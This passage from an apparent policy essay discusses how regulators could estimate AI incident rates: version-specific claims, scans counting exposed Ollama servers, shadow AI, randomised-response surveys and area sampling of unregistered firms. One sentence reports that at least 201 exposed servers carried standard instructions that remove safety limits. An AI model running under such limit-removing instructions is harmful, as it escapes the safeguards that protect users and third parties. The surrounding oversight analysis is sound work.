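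Inspectors would also have to follow up every suspicious result. Vets retest each positive animal until they can confirm or dismiss the infection, so they can usually assume that their surveillance raises no false alarms. If an AI provider has deleted the relevant logs, inspectors may be unable to confirm or dismiss a suspected incident. They should then report the case as unresolved, and the regulator should not make the claim.

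Claims about AI would expire quickly. Veterinary models include the chance that a disease has entered the region since the last tests. A new version of an AI model is a greater problem because it can reach every customer on the same day and behave differently from the old one. Each claim would therefore have to specify the version and lapse when the provider replaced it, unless tests showed that the new version behaved similarly.

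Livestock authorities also have the advantage that farmers want to take part, because a region that loses its disease-free status may face restrictions on moving and selling cattle. A firm that runs an AI agent loses nothing by staying off a register unless the law penalises it, or its insurers and customers insist on registration.

A design prevalence of 0.5% would allow up to 50 affected firms among 10,000. That may be acceptable for minor unauthorised access, but not for an incident that could kill people. The veterinary method is best suited to ruling out a widespread fault, and can't rule out a single catastrophic event. It also gives no assurance about firms missing from the register.

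### Counting models on private machines

The best evidence about unregistered private deployments comes from scans for Ollama, a popular program for running downloaded models. By default, an installation accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but some settings open it to the whole internet. Anyone who scans internet addresses can then find it and see which models it offers.

Xu, Li and colleagues scanned for such servers every day for a year, starting in February 2025, and reported the results in *Ollama in the Wild* (2026). SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a similar project with the scanning company Censys. Censys's *Ollama Drama* and LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) provide two other counts.

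| Scan | Period | Servers found |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Daily for a year | 152,137 addresses in total, 16,059 on the last day |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | 175,108 in total, with a persistent core of 23,000 |
| Censys | One day | 21,100 |
| LeakIX | Continuous scanning, reported in February 2026 | 12,269 |

The two large totals are misleading because they count every address that ever appeared. Half the addresses that Xu and colleagues found were visible on five days or fewer, and a computer that changes address can appear several times. Probably between 12,000 and 23,000 servers are exposed on a given day.

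The search method can also create a false trend. A blog post, *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, reports that a query on the search engine Shodan found 1,139 exposed servers in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026. The post argues that better indexing explains only part of this rise, but the daily scans suggest that it explains most of it. Every complete daily scan found at least about 10,000 servers, so Shodan had probably missed around nine in ten of them in September.

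This count also includes only exposed servers, because Xu and colleagues could not detect models behind a firewall or on a non-standard port. Nobody knows what share of self-hosted models is exposed. If it is one in ten, 16,000 exposed servers would imply 160,000 in all, but if it is one in 1,000, there would be 16 million. The owners of exposed servers are also probably less careful than average, so an incident rate measured among them would not apply to the rest.

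Scans show what a server could do, but not what people use it for. SentinelLABS, part of a company that sells security products, found that nearly half of the servers offered models that can use software tools, and at least 201 had standard instructions that remove safety limits. The most common model in the daily scans was only 271 megabytes and could not do much damage by itself. Some of the servers may be decoys set up to study attackers.

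Download counts cover models that scans can't reach, but they can overstate or understate use. An automated testing system may download a fresh copy every time it runs, while a firm may download a model once and copy it to 1,000 computers.

### AI use that employers don't know about

A firm can be on the register while much of its AI use is not. Suppose the haulage firm registers its accounts agent, but a dispatcher pastes customers' addresses into a chatbot on his own phone to plan routes. An inspector who checks only the registered agent will miss this. The coverage c should therefore measure the share of AI use that inspectors can check, not the share of firms registered.

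Unapproved use of this kind is often called "shadow AI". Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned in September 2026 that it could expose company and customer data, according to a Mondaq summary that gives no estimate of how common the practice is. The agency recommended giving staff secure alternatives instead of banning AI tools entirely, which may also make more of their AI use visible.

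Employee surveys of unapproved AI use can be inaccurate, because people may not admit to breaking company rules and some don't know which tools their employer has approved. Surveys by companies that sell monitoring software deserve extra caution, because a high figure helps their sales.

Randomised response can make it safer for employees to admit in a survey that they use unapproved AI. Each employee secretly tosses a coin, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 60% of employees say yes, about 50 percentage points come from the coin. The other 10 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 20% of employees use unapproved AI. Nobody can tell whether a particular employee's "yes" was an admission. The method needs a larger sample than a direct question, and it measures only use, not harm.

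### Reaching the deployments outside the frame

Registering more firms directly increases coverage. If 1,500 of the 2,000 unregistered firms joined the register and the inspection results stayed the same, the overall limit without any assumption would fall from 20.08% to about 5.1%. But the remaining 500 firms might be the riskiest, so the regulator might have to replace "ten times" with a higher number.

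Hosting companies could help find self-hosted models. Ten hosting companies accounted for 47% of Xu and colleagues' observations. A hosting company could warn customers whose servers are exposed and tell them how to register. It would have to do this continually, because about 6% of the exposed addresses changed every day. These warnings would not reach computers in people's homes, and requiring hosting companies to identify their customers to a regulator would raise privacy problems.

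Inspecting registered firms at random can reveal incidents that those firms hide or overlook, but not incidents at unregistered firms. To find unregistered firms, the regulator could choose small areas at random, such as a few streets or an industrial estate, and visit every business there. If 200 of these businesses used AI agents and 150 were on the register, the register would cover about 75% of firms that use agents. The other 50 would be close to a random sample of unregistered firms, and inspectors could examine them. This would be expensive, and inspectors would need legal power to enter firms that had never agreed to take part.

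A sentinel network could apply the same idea by moving some of its sites each year. Fixed sites are better for following a trend, because changes in the figures can't come from a change of sites. By moving sites, the network reaches more firms over time and gives each one less time to tire of reporting. It could keep half of its sites fixed and move the other half, as long as it chose some of the new ones from outside the register.

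Hospitals and fraud desks can detect incidents where the harm occurs, without a list of deployments. Their reports could also provide evidence for the "ten times" assumption. Suppose unregistered firms make up 20% of all firms using an agent, but investigators trace 60% of victim-reported break-ins to them. Their rate of break-ins per firm is then (60 / 20) / (40 / 80), or six times that of registered firms. This assumes that victims are equally likely to notice and report both kinds of break-in, and that investigators can trace them equally well. Tracing may be harder for self-hosted models, since SentinelLABS could not classify the networks of 16% to 19% of the servers it found.

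This approach depends on a victim who notices the harm, so it would probably miss a biased hiring tool at an unregistered firm.
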